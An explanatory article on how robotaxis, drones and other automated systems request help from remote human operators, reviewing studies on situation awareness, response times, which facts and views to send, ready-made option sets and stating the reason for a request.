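# What to tell a person who must take over from an automated system, and whether to offer ready-made options

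## When an automated system asks a person for help

A request for help is a message in which an automated system asks a person to decide something or to take control. Driverless taxis, drones and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer all send such requests. The person who gets one has usually been busy with something else and must work out what is going on, choose what to do and send that choice to the machine, often while a passenger or a line of traffic waits. How well this goes depends partly on the facts and the reason the message gives, and on whether it lists possible actions.

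Suppose a robotaxi is driving on a two-way street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. It stops behind a delivery van that is double-parked in its lane with the hazard lights on. To get past, it would have to cross the solid line into the oncoming lane. A human driver would see the courier carrying a parcel up some steps, check for oncoming cars and go round. The robotaxi's cameras show the same street, but its software cannot tell whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic, and its rules do not let it cross the line without permission, so it sends a request for help to a person. Some robotaxis may manage this van unaided, but every system has some situation like this that it cannot handle alone.

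### Who answers

In a car with a person behind the wheel, the system requests a takeover with a warning sound or light, and the person must then steer and brake. The car is often still moving, so the person has only seconds to respond.

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it sends its request over a mobile network to a remote operator, who can help in two ways. In remote driving, the operator watches video from the car and steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, the operator supplies information, a permission or a plan, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. If the car were stuck behind the van, a remote driver would steer it round, while a remote assistant would tell it that the van is parked and that it may cross the line, and the car would work out its own path and when to go.

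In practice, these terms are used less consistently. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared existing definitions, starting from J3016, the engineering body SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. They found that "remote management" covers remote driving, monitoring and assistance in a document discussed at the United Nations, but everything except driving in a research survey. They also describe "event-based" remote driving, in which the operator drives for a limited time or distance at the vehicle's request and then hands the task back. This is the only kind of remote driving that begins with a request for help, since no request is involved when someone drives the whole trip remotely.

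*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a control centre for driverless vehicles. At the time, German law prohibited remote driving but not remote assistance. Since 1 December 2025, a new regulation has allowed remote driving on German public roads, subject to approval. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, does not use remote drivers. Waymo (2026) says its assistants answer specific requests but do not watch any vehicle continuously, and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. In *Fleet response* (2024), the company compared the arrangement to phoning a friend.

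The information a request must provide depends on the person's role. A remote driver must know distances and speeds well enough to drive. A remote assistant may need only enough to answer one question, such as whether the driver of the van ahead is about to come back. If the answer is wrong, the car's own sensors still offer some protection against a collision, but none against other mistakes, such as waiting ten minutes behind a van that nobody intends to move.

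### From the stop to the drive-off

Wolf and colleagues describe the sequence with a state diagram, a chart of the conditions a vehicle can be in and the events that move it from one condition to another. They based it on the literature and on regular meetings of people who build, test and operate automated vehicles.

In the example of the parked van, the process runs roughly as follows. The software detects that it cannot calculate a valid path. The vehicle then brings itself to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre; the stable standstill that results is the minimal risk condition. Stopping behind a parked van does almost no harm, but on a fast road it could be the most dangerous step, and Wolf and colleagues assume that it always succeeds. The vehicle then sends its request for help automatically. It can also ask earlier, while still driving, for someone to monitor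 it when the software is uncertain. If all the operators are busy, the request waits.

An operator then connects and tries to understand the scene from video, vehicle data and a map. If the van has left in the meantime, the operator can release the car to carry on. If the car has broken down, the operator shuts off the automation and someone drives out to it. Otherwise, the operator enters an alternative manoeuvre, here passing the van on the left. If the attempt fails because the network is poor or the car lacks the necessary function, the car stays where it is. If it works, the car drives on and the operator watches until ending the connection. Wolf and colleagues treat this monitoring as compulsory when a manoeuvre takes the car outside the conditions it was designed for, as crossing a solid line does.

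Nobody had yet validated the diagram on the road when Wolf and colleagues published it. It also omits two important numbers, which they leave to practical tests: how soon a vehicle should request help and how quickly a person must answer.

### Adding up the time

The time a request takes is the sum of its stages:

Total time = detection + safe stop + transmission + queue + orientation + decision + entry + monitoring

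The passenger mostly cares about everything up to entry, because the car moves after that. The operator's working time runs from orientation to the end of monitoring.

Designers can reduce this sum with two tools, context and option sets, which act on different stages. Context is the facts sent with the request, such as the type of vehicle, its location, the reason for asking and what has just happened. An option set is a short list of possible actions or answers that the system prepares and the person picks from.

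| Stage | Behind the van | Can context shorten it? | Can an option set shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software concludes that its lane is blocked | No | No |
| Safe stop | The car comes to a standstill | No | No |
| Transmission | The message and video reach the operator | No, and more data may lengthen it | No |
| Queue | The request waits for a free operator | Indirectly | Indirectly |
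| Orientation | The operator grasps what the van is doing | Yes, this is its main use | Perhaps a little, since the options hint at the question |
| Decision | The operator chooses to wait, pass or turn round | Somewhat | Yes |
| Entry | The operator clicks an answer or draws a path | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | The car passes the van while the operator watches | Hardly | Hardly |

Each "yes" in the table adds facts or options that the operator has to read. If none of the options is acceptable, the operator has read them for nothing and must still enter an instruction by hand.

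Transmission takes up a tiny part of the total time in remote assistance. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, and a person then spends many seconds looking at the scene. The delay would matter much more to a remote driver, because the picture has to travel one way and the steering command the other. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers roughly four to seven metres during that round trip.

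Handling each request slightly faster can greatly shorten the wait for an operator. In an invented example, a single operator receives 30 requests an hour at random moments and takes 90 seconds on average to handle each one. The operator is then busy 75% of the time, and the simplest model in queueing theory (one server, handling times that vary at random) gives an average wait of 270 seconds before the operator opens a request. Cutting the average handling time by 30 seconds, to 60, cuts the average wait by three and a half minutes, to 60 seconds. The effect is much smaller for a big team sharing one queue, unless the team is working close to its limit. Waymo, for example, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026.

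The breakdown of human time comes from research on drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, wanted to know how many uncrewed aircraft one person can supervise. An older formula divides the time a vehicle can run acceptably on its own (neglect time, NT) by the time a person needs to help it (interaction time, IT), and adds one:

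Number of vehicles = NT / IT + 1

With 20 minutes between requests and one minute of help each time, one person could look after 21 vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell objected that this leaves out waiting. A vehicle waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another one, and it also waits when the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They added both to the denominator as wait time, WT:

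Number of vehicles = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

One minute of waiting per request reduces the 21 vehicles to 11, and even that is meant as an upper limit. As they define it, interaction time covers identifying the problem, solving it and communicating the solution. These steps correspond to orientation, decision and entry in the sum above.

They then applied the formula to a simulation in which people supervised four military drones. Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones were so automated that operators stepped in only for exceptions, this delay alone lowered it by 36%. A robotaxi that reports its own trouble should lose less time this way than a drone whose operator has to notice the trouble. But some of the delay may move into the vehicle, if its software takes, say, two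 minutes to conclude that it is stuck before alerting the operator.

### Starting from nothing

During orientation, the operator acquires situation awareness. The usual account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. At the first level, the operator sees a van, flashing lights, a solid line and a cyclist coming the other way. At the second, the operator understands that the van is parked, with its driver gone, and that the robotaxi is not in a queue for a traffic light. At the third, the operator expects that the van will stay put for the next minute and that the cyclist will have passed in five seconds, leaving a gap.

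A driver in the seat builds up an understanding of the situation over the whole trip. Even one who has been playing a game on a tablet has felt the car slow down, has heard the traffic and knows roughly what sort of street it is on. A remote operator starts with no such knowledge of the van's situation, because a moment earlier they were helping another car in another city or had no task at all. Video also gives them weaker cues to distance than a windscreen would, no feeling of motion and often little sound. Remote operators do have some advantages, such as cameras facing every way at once and information from the rest of the fleet, but these take time to look through as well.

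In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a view from above and marked whether they were going faster or slower than their own. Errors in placing the cars stopped shrinking noticeably once clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, though some later accounts give this range as 7 to 20 seconds. Judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, so people may need longer than that. It makes sense that speed takes longer, because a person has to find the cars before tracking how they move.

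These figures come from people who watched videos and didn't have to drive or decide anything. The participants came from an engineering university, knew what task was coming and had no distracting activity to put down first. Lu and colleagues say the real times may be longer. The task also didn't cover most of Endsley's second level, since participants didn't have to say which cars mattered or why. Results differed a lot between traffic scenes of the same length, so Lu and colleagues concluded that no single warning time suits every request.

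Driving simulator studies have found similar times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. They needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as accurately as drivers who had been in control all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness.

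None of these numbers can be taken as a remote operator's orientation time. A remote operator starts out knowing less about the situation than a driver does, which suggests a longer time, but the car is often stationary and the question narrower, so the time could also be shorter. Scholtz measured it directly for semi-autonomous vehicles in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*. Giving the operator a reason for the request can make a large difference to the orientation time.

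### All the options, a few, or one

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), the classic reference for the decision stage, reviewed how people and computers share the work of controlling underwater vehicles from a distance. It introduced a ten-step scale of automation that runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting without human input. At a few of the steps in between, in the wording that later became standard, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, narrows them down to a few, or suggests one.

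For the van, a complete set would include every manoeuvre the car can perform, such as reversing to the last junction or ending the trip and letting the passenger out. A narrowed list might include only waiting, passing on the left and turning round. A single suggestion would be to pass on the left, which the operator could refuse.

Each narrowing gives the operator less to read but leaves more of the judgement to the system, which sent the request because it could not judge the situation. If the software has mistaken the parked van for the tail of a traffic jam, its list will probably include "wait" but may not include "pass on the left". With a single suggestion, the operator may not even notice that an option is missing. Cummings and Mitchell warn that more automated decision-making brings a risk of automation bias, the habit of following a system's advice when the available evidence shows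 that it is wrong. In the van example, that evidence might be a courier on the steps with a parcel, clearly visible on the operator's screen.

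## Which facts and views to send with the request

The courier on the steps helps the operator only if a camera shows the steps and the operator looks at that picture before deciding. The robotaxi could also send many other things, such as side and rear views, a map, its speed and battery charge, the number of people on board and the weather. Each takes the operator time to read, or at least to recognise as something to skip.

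That reading time also lengthens the queue. For the single operator with 30 requests an hour, ten more items that take a second each to read would raise the average handling time from 60 seconds to 70, and the average wait from 60 seconds to 98. The average passenger would therefore be delayed by another 48 seconds. The new items would have to improve the operator's answers considerably to justify that delay.

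Designers have mostly chosen which facts and views to send by asking people what they need. A few researchers have also added or removed an item and measured how people performed, and the results don't always match what people ask for.

### What operators and experts ask for

Interviews tend to produce long lists of requirements. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) describes how Graf and Hussmann interviewed people from the car industry about remote driving and collected 80 information requirements, including the vehicle's position and the display of nearby objects. Graf and Hussmann then cut these to the 20 they considered critical for safety.

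The first list was understandably long, because people in an interview can ask for another item without giving anything up. Interviews are good for finding needs that a designer would never think of, since people who do the work remember the unusual cases. They are a poor way to rank those needs, because a fact that somebody badly needed once can sound as important as one they use every day. The cut to 20 was also a matter of judgement, so the result is a shortlist for designers to test rather than a finished screen.

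Wolf and Diermeyer tried to rank the items more systematically. They sorted the contents of more than 60 screen designs for remote operation and ordinary cars into 57 kinds of information. Nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, then rated every kind as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at each of five stages: self-driving before the request, the transition to remote operation, the remote operation itself, the transition back, and self-driving afterwards. Five experts imagined remote driving and four imagined remote assistance.

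Some of their average ratings for the transition to remote operation and for the operation itself were:

| Information | Remote driving, transition | Remote driving, under way | Remote assistance, transition | Remote assistance, under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Outside sound | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
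| Highlighted traffic signs | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Occupied seats | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Local time | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle model | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Oil temperature | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In remote driving, several items mattered most at the transition, when the operator was still finding out what sort of vehicle and trip it was. The vehicle model was one of them, although even then it was only "nice to have". Maps, routes and trip information mattered more for remote assistance, and highlighted signs, lights and road users mattered more for remote driving. That fits the two jobs, since an assistant often has to choose where the vehicle should go next.

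The small differences in the table don't mean much. The assistance group had four people, so if one expert rates an item a step higher, its average rises by 0.25. Wolf and Diermeyer assigned the experts to the two groups at random, without regard to their backgrounds. Sound from inside the cabin scored 2.00 for remote driving and 0.75 for assistance, and they suspect this is because more of the remote driving group worked in passenger transport and more of the assistance group in logistics.

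A rating study also covers only the items on its list. The 57 items came from existing screens and include neither the local traffic law nor a record of what has just happened to the vehicle. Both could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to send a car across a solid line.

Wolf and Diermeyer then built a screen with 29 of the items and had 36 people use it online. The participants guided a vehicle along about 50 metres of an American street by clicking on photographs, then rated the same items. They gave the map 1.14 and the camera inside the car 0.56, while the experts had given them 1.75 and 1.25 for the same stage. The participants hadn't needed either item to guide the vehicle down the street. Four of them complained that the screen held too much information for the task.

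Another version of the prototype hid some items while the car drove itself. People finished 16% faster with this version and rated it easier to use. But practice could explain the whole gain, because everyone used it second, on the same street, and a third of them noticed no difference between the two versions.

The gap between experts and newcomers is even wider in a study from Karlsruhe. Nick, Käppler and Deml, in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (2026), asked 18 people to help a vehicle through six filmed traffic situations, using three ways of entering an answer. The participants then rated the information on a scale from 1 (not relevant at all) to 7 (very relevant):

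| Information | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Front view | 7.00 |
| Left and right mirrors | 5.00 |
| Speed | 2.61 |
| Sensor information | 2.39 |
| Map | 1.72 |
| Passenger information | 1.18 |

All 18 participants gave the front view the full seven points. Nick and colleagues advise against concluding from the low ratings for maps and passenger information that operators can do without them. Passenger information was on the screen, but no situation called for it. The sensors never failed, and the dashboard was a still image, which must have made the speed display fairly useless too.

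The Munich experts rated the map high because they were thinking of the whole job, including blocked roads and missed turnings. The people in Karlsruhe rated it low because they were thinking of the obstacles they had just dealt with, so the two ratings don't really conflict. Ratings after a trial mostly show which facts the trial required, and designers who choose the situations before the screen can get almost any ranking they like.

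Expert ratings are still an easy way to exclude clearly unhelpful items, such as oil temperature. For items with middling ratings, it is more useful to ask which decision each one would change.

### Which decision would each fact change?

In the case of the robotaxi behind the van, a fact is useful if it could change whether the operator waits, passes on the left or turns round.

The type of vehicle could matter on a narrow street. A small car may fit through the gap beside the van when a shuttle bus would not, and the bus may also be unable to turn round. If the fleet has only one model, the operator already knows its size and doesn't need this item. Vehicle type also matters less in remote assistance, because the vehicle can stop itself from entering a gap that is too tight. A remote driver has to know the width before moving off, which may be why the Munich ratings were highest at the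 transition.

The car's location matters when the answer depends on something outside the camera image. A map shows whether a side street ahead leads back to the route, and whether the car is blocking a fire station exit, in which case waiting is the worst of the three answers. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, reviews earlier work on robots in which map-based displays gave people a better idea of where the robot was, while video-based displays gave them a better idea of what was near it. Mutzenich recommends combining the two. She also warns that detailed digital maps may lack recent changes to the road, which is a problem because roadworks that shift the lanes are a common reason for automated vehicles to stop.

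Local traffic rules determine whether passing the van is legal. Countries differ on when a driver may cross a solid line to get round an obstruction, and the operator may be in another country, as some of Waymo's assistants are. An operator who has the rule wrong will either approve an illegal manoeuvre or keep the passenger waiting needlessly. Operators have no time to consult a traffic code during a request, but one line on whether the law permits this manoeuvre on this street would take perhaps two seconds to read. They need it only when the manoeuvre would break an ordinary rule of the road.

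The right decision can depend on whether the car has passengers and what they are doing. If the car is empty, a five-minute wait matters little, except to the traffic behind. If someone is getting out, the car must not move. If a passenger is unbelted, the operator may want to speak to them before approving a sharp turn. German law also requires the operator to contact passengers after a vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, so the operator must at least know whether there are any. None of this came up in Karlsruhe, where the item scored 1.18.

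Recent events can reverse a decision. A car that has stood behind the van for ten seconds should probably wait a little, but after six minutes it should probably pass. If a colleague tried to send the car past the van a minute ago and it stopped again, the operator needs to know that before trying the same thing. The most serious case is a collision. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged them several metres. An operator who joins after an impact and sees an empty road ahead has no reason to keep the car still unless the request includes what happened before.

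Mutzenich suggests that operators could ask for a short video of the seconds before the stop. She adds that its value compared with live pictures would depend on the case. For the van, a clip could show the courier getting out, confirming that the van is parked. A clip of a car approaching a fallen branch would take the operator ten seconds to watch and add nothing to the live picture of the branch.

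### Adding or removing a view

People in Karlsruhe gave the mirrors 5 out of 7. Mutzenich tested something very similar and found that it made awareness worse.

She showed 16 short films of driving in Britain, shot from the front of a car, to 94 people who had held a British licence for at least three years. Some films had sound, and some had a smaller picture of the road behind in the top left corner, like a rear-view mirror. Everyone saw four films in each combination: front view alone, with the rear view, with sound, and with both. After each film they answered three written questions, one for each level of situation awareness. They might have to give the colour of the traffic lights, explain why the car was waiting behind another one, or predict which way it would go next. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

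People got about half the answers right. They did significantly worse with the rear view, though the effect size was only 0.01, the bottom of the range researchers usually call small. The result held when Mutzenich counted only the correct answers that people were confident about. Sound made no difference. She had expected both the rear view and sound to help.

To keep the comparison fair, Mutzenich wrote questions that people could answer from the front view alone, so the rear view could only distract them. The experiment found that it did, even though the sensible thing was to ignore it. This doesn't mean that operators should lose a rear view they need. The rear view also covered a corner of the front view. Mutzenich had checked that this corner held nothing relevant to the questions, but she suggests that future studies put a black box there in the films without a rear view. Nobody had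 to drive or choose a manoeuvre, and she calls her conclusion tentative.

Operators also don't seem to notice when a screen is overloaded. Mutzenich asked after each block of films how mentally demanding the questions had been, and the average ratings all fell between 64 and 66 out of 100, with no significant difference. This is weak evidence because she used only one question per block, but it suggests that asking operators whether a screen feels overloaded may not reveal the problem.

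The way people look around a scene also affects how quickly and accurately they decide. In another experiment in the thesis, people watched 360-degree films from a stationary car that needed help and chose whether it should go left, right, forward or back. Some wore a headset and looked around by turning their heads, and others moved the view on a screen with a mouse. The films held the same information, but people with the headset took 80% as long to decide as people using the screen and were more than twice as likely to choose correctly. Mutzenich recommends headsets only for short periods of work because of the strain they cause.

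In a study at the German Aerospace Center, *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (2026), Schrank, Kaas and colleagues compared points of view more directly. They put 37 people in charge of a simulated shuttle that had to turn left at a busy junction but could not get information from the traffic light. The participants watched the oncoming traffic, waited for a gap and pressed a button to release the shuttle. They saw the junction from the driver's position, from directly above, or from above and behind the vehicle. Fog cut visibility to 25 metres in half of the trials. The display also drew three-dimensional boxes around the relevant road users in half of the trials, using data from the vehicle's sensors.

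The point of view had little effect by itself. People decided very slightly faster with the view from directly above than with the one from above and behind, and the driver's view did not differ significantly from either. The choice of view did not significantly affect collisions, distance to oncoming vehicles, awareness or workload, but it did interact with the other conditions. For example, the boxes partly offset the disadvantage of the view from above and behind in keeping a distance. Schrank and colleagues conclude that the best view depends on the situation, which is reasonable but gives a designer little guidance on which view to choose.

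The boxes made a much bigger difference. With them, people had fewer collisions, left more room, rated their own awareness higher and found the task less demanding. In fog, their performance and awareness came close to the levels without fog. The one apparent drawback was that decisions took longer, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This may not be a drawback, because someone who can see every cyclist will pass up a doubtful gap and wait for a better one, which is worth the extra seconds at a junction.

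Adding the rear view hurt slightly in one experiment, while adding the boxes helped a lot in the other. The most likely reason is that the boxes marked exactly what the decision depended on, in the place where people were already looking. The rear view was a separate picture that showed nothing anyone needed. "Information overload" is a slightly misleading name for the problem because it suggests that the total amount of information is what matters, yet the boxes added to the display and still lowered the workload.

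The simulation does not settle how reliable the boxes would be on a real street, where they would come from the sensors and software of a vehicle that has just asked for help. If the software misses a pedestrian in the fog, the operator sees boxes around everyone else and may assume the unmarked space is clear.

### A full workplace, and an alert that went missing

In an earlier study at the same German centre, *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (2024), Schrank, Walocha and colleagues built and tested a desk with seven monitors: three for video, and one each for technical details, incoming requests, a map and touch input. All 34 participants, aged 23 to 31, had the kind of engineering or technical qualification that German law requires of a remote operator.

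At first, the desk showed only the number of the vehicle making the request, its position and the problem. When the operator accepted the request, the desk showed the latest video, the location on the map, the technical state and a suggested action. The participants worked through three kinds of request. In one, the vehicle treated the reflection of buildings in a puddle as a possible obstacle, so the operator only had to give clearance. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, much like the van, and the operator set points for a path round it. In the third, the road was closed and the operator picked another route.

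Participants took about seven seconds to accept a request. They then took 33 seconds to finish the task for the puddle, 51 for the blocked lane and 46 for the closed road. Those times cover orientation, decision and entry together, and the participants had just rehearsed the same three problems.

The researchers then made the work harder by having participants listen to a digit every five seconds and say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. With the harder version, the blocked lane and the closed road each took 54 seconds. Participants' ratings of their own awareness fell from about 7.6 to 6.0, on a scale from −5 to 13. Their scores on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt, rose from about 6.5 to 10.3 out of 21. People seem to have been slightly faster with the easier version than with no extra task, but the trials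 without digits always came first, so they had more practice by the time the digits began.

A remote operator may well be talking to a worried passenger or keeping an eye on a second request, rather than matching digits. Schrank and colleagues suggest giving conversations with passengers to someone else. They also conclude that the screens should show only what the task needs, citing a good usability score of 76 out of 100. That conclusion may be right, but the score can't support it because everyone used the same seven monitors. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether the map helped, whether the technical details got in the way, or whether four monitors would have worked as well.

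Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested the effect of an alert by removing it, and got the opposite of the result they had expected. In their simulation, 24 people watched three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time and decided when one of them needed help. Each vehicle had a forward-facing video, a line of text explaining why it had stopped, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a coloured border. The border was green while the vehicle was moving, amber after it had been stationary for ten seconds, and red when the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

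Near the end of each session, one vehicle stopped for much longer than ten seconds and its border stayed green. Without the alert, people intervened more often, both when the vehicle was in trouble and when it was fine. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. The alert had discouraged people from intervening, which was more useful when nothing was wrong than when something was.

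The researchers attribute this to a general human preference for acting over waiting, and to the discomfort of watching an event that doesn't finish. The alert eased both because it gave the impression that the vehicle had detected that it was stopped, even though it told people nothing about the stop beyond what the timer already showed.

Another explanation seems at least as likely. The participants had learned that a green border meant "not stopped", but now they saw one around a vehicle that was plainly standing still while its timer ran. They may have concluded that the vehicle was faulty, which would be a good reason to call for help. If so, the effect came from two items on the screen contradicting each other, and a screen that never had a coloured border might not produce it.

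The passenger stops are the most useful part of this study for choosing which facts to send. Of the unnecessary interventions, 53.7% came while passengers were getting in or out, while traffic lights accounted for 22.4% and congestion for 17.4%. Participants said they couldn't tell how the boarding was going, and one said that as time passed, the stop began to look like a malfunction. Some asked for a camera inside the vehicle or for updates on the passengers.

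The length of the stops explains part of this. Passenger stops lasted 45 seconds on average and traffic-light stops 21, and the likelihood of an intervention rose steeply with the length of a stop (a correlation of 0.83). But the lack of information also plays a part, because a long stop is worrying when nothing on the screen explains it. A short message such as "passenger still boarding" would explain it. The people in Karlsruhe rated this kind of information at 1.18 out of 7.

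### Sorting the facts

None of these experiments measured the effect of giving an operator the vehicle type, the local traffic rules or a clip of recent events. Designers have to reason about which of these to send, then test their choice. The following procedure is one way to do this.

For each reason a vehicle might request help, designers can list the answers an operator could give. A fact is worth sending with that request if two realistic values of it would lead to different answers. For a blocked lane, the answer would depend on whether a courier is present or nobody is near the van, but not on whether the battery charge is 60% or 80%. A fact that wouldn't change the answer to any type of request can be left out.

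Next, estimate whether the fact is worth reading. Call *p* the share of requests in which it changes the answer, *L* the time lost when the operator gets that answer wrong, and *t* the time it takes to read. Showing the fact pays if

*p* × *L* > *t*

Suppose that someone is getting in or out in 2% of requests, and that overlooking this wastes two minutes. Then *p* × *L* is 2.4 seconds, so an icon that takes one second to read is worth including in every request. Suppose also that a route map takes two seconds to read and changes the answer for 1% of blocked lanes and 80% of closed roads, and that each wrong answer wastes a minute. Before subtracting reading time, the map saves an average of 0.6 seconds for a blocked lane and 48 seconds for a closed road, so it should appear only for closed roads. These numbers are invented, but an operating company could estimate real ones from its own records.

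The formula doesn't work for injuries, because nobody should convert them into seconds. The request should show a possible collision, an open door or a person close to the wheels whenever the vehicle detects one, whatever prompted the request. The same approach works for facts that matter only at extreme values. A battery gauge is clutter on most requests, but a warning that appears at 5% charge takes up no space the rest of the time.

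For a fleet with several vehicle types, the sorting might come out like this:

| Group | Which facts belong in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always shown | Facts that often change the answer, or that reveal a wrong reason | Front view, time since the stop, whether anyone is on board, vehicle type |
| Shown for certain reasons | Facts that matter a lot for some requests and hardly at all for others | Rule on crossing the line for a blocked lane, route map for a closed road, rear view for reversing, boarding status for a passenger stop |
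| On demand | Facts that rarely change the answer and that an operator will think of asking for | Further cameras, cabin sound, technical details, a longer recording |

The second group depends on the vehicle identifying the reason correctly. If it mistakes the parked van for the end of a traffic jam, it will send the facts for traffic jams and leave out the rule about the line. The facts in the first group must therefore be enough for an operator to notice the error, which is another reason to always send a wide front view.

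Operators have to remember that on-demand items exist and then take time to fetch them. Mutzenich cites early field trials in which operators of semi-autonomous vehicles began by looking around with the cameras whenever a problem came up, although this added a fixed 18 seconds before the vehicle could move again. If operators keep fetching the same view for the same kind of request, that view belongs in the second group. Mutzenich also describes a robot competition in which an operator turned the camera to one side, forgot to turn it back and drove the robot into the crowd, believing he was looking straight ahead. A view that an operator has moved should return to its normal position before the vehicle sets off.

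Designers must also decide what the operator sees when the vehicle lacks a fact. Bogg and Birrell suggest a confirming message when the vehicle is handling the situation and no message when it is uncertain, because people were readier to step in when the alert was missing. But they also stepped in more often when nothing was wrong, and an operator can't tell deliberate silence from a lost connection. The word "unknown" in the passenger field takes no longer to read than a number, and an operator who sees it knows to check the cabin camera before sending the car past the van.

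## Telling the person why help is needed

The video from the robotaxi shows the operator a van and a solid line, but it doesn't show why the software needs help. The software may have failed to find a path, it may have found one it isn't allowed to take, or a sensor on the roof may have stopped working. The operator would respond differently in each case. If the request gives the correct reason, the operator doesn't have to work it out.

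### Off-road robots with and without a stated cause

The largest reported time saving comes from two field trials of a semi-autonomous off-road vehicle, one in arid terrain and one in woodland. *Operator interventions in autonomous off-road driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) analysed why and how operators stepped in, and how long they took to understand the situation first. Operators needed about 29 seconds when the request gave "plan failure" as the cause, for example because the ground along the planned course was too bumpy. They needed 162 seconds on average when the vehicle asked for help but could not specify a cause.

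A 133-second gap would matter a great deal to a robotaxi service. Suppose the single operator with 30 requests an hour normally handles each one in 60 seconds, but one request in ten arrives without a stated cause and takes 133 seconds longer. The average handling time rises to about 73 seconds, and the average wait for the operator nearly doubles, from 60 seconds to about 115.

But the message probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the stops that came with a cause weren't chosen at random. The robot gave a cause when its software could identify the problem, and those problems are probably simpler. When the software can't identify the problem, the robot may have a faulty sensor or several small problems at once, which an operator would need longer to understand with any message.

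To isolate the effect of the message, we would need to know how long operators take to understand a plan failure when nobody tells them it is one. If they took 60 seconds, the message would save 31 seconds, and the other 102 seconds of the difference would come from the difficulty of the unnamed problems. If they took 150 seconds, the message would save 121. The field trials are compatible with either figure. Operators needed half a minute even when told the cause, and in the companion paper Scholtz judged that one operator could control only two such robots.

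Experiments in which the researchers chose the explanation give better evidence that the words themselves help. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), people who weren't robotics experts had to understand what had gone wrong with a robot and choose a fix. An explanation that described the context of the failure led to significantly better choices than the baseline or one that covered only the robot's action.

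The follow-up, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), found that a useful explanation should also include the actions that had already succeeded. This combination was particularly important for internal errors, which cause no visible change around the robot. The combination didn't help everyone. The researchers also assumed that explanations could be as long as necessary, but a passenger waiting behind a van might not want a long one. They measured whether people chose correctly, so we don't know how much time the explanations save.

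### What a reason does for a driver in the seat

Drivers generally like to know why they have to take over. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, had 23 people play a number puzzle on a tablet in a simulated self-driving car. In the simplest version, a beep 15 seconds before a construction zone was the only signal to take over. Other versions added a notice 15 seconds before the beep, a spoken explanation, or both. Participants preferred the notice and the explanations to the beep alone. A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, describes four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed, but too much information overwhelmed them.

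Explanations don't necessarily make people trust the car more. In a simulator experiment in Munich, half of the 40 participants received an explanation after each of three takeovers. They felt they understood the system better, but their trust and acceptance were no higher than the other participants'. Their trust fell after a takeover for roadworks, perhaps because they had expected a self-driving car to cope with them.

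Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, compared how well informed people felt with how much they had noticed. In an online study, they showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated ride along a highway. Eight of the nine groups saw a request to take over eleven seconds before the end, as the car approached roadworks, and the ninth saw no request. The displays had four levels of detail, each with and without spoken information.

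Afterwards, participants rated the system and answered four questions about the scene: the speed limit at the roadworks, the number of people there, the colour of the car in front, and whether their own car had overtaken a truck. The groups without spoken information scored as follows:

| What the display contained | Agreement that it showed all relevant information (1 to 5) | Correct answers out of 4 |
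|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| Request and countdown | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| The same, with the reason | 4.16 | 1.16 |
| Distances, nearby vehicles and speed limit | 3.96 | 1.72 |
| The same, with highlighted objects | 3.76 | 1.72 |

People who saw the reason felt the best informed, but only about one in four of their answers was correct. The group that received no request gave slightly more correct answers. No two groups differed significantly in correct answers, so this isn't evidence that giving a reason makes people less aware. Colley and colleagues conclude that simply telling people to take over is enough.

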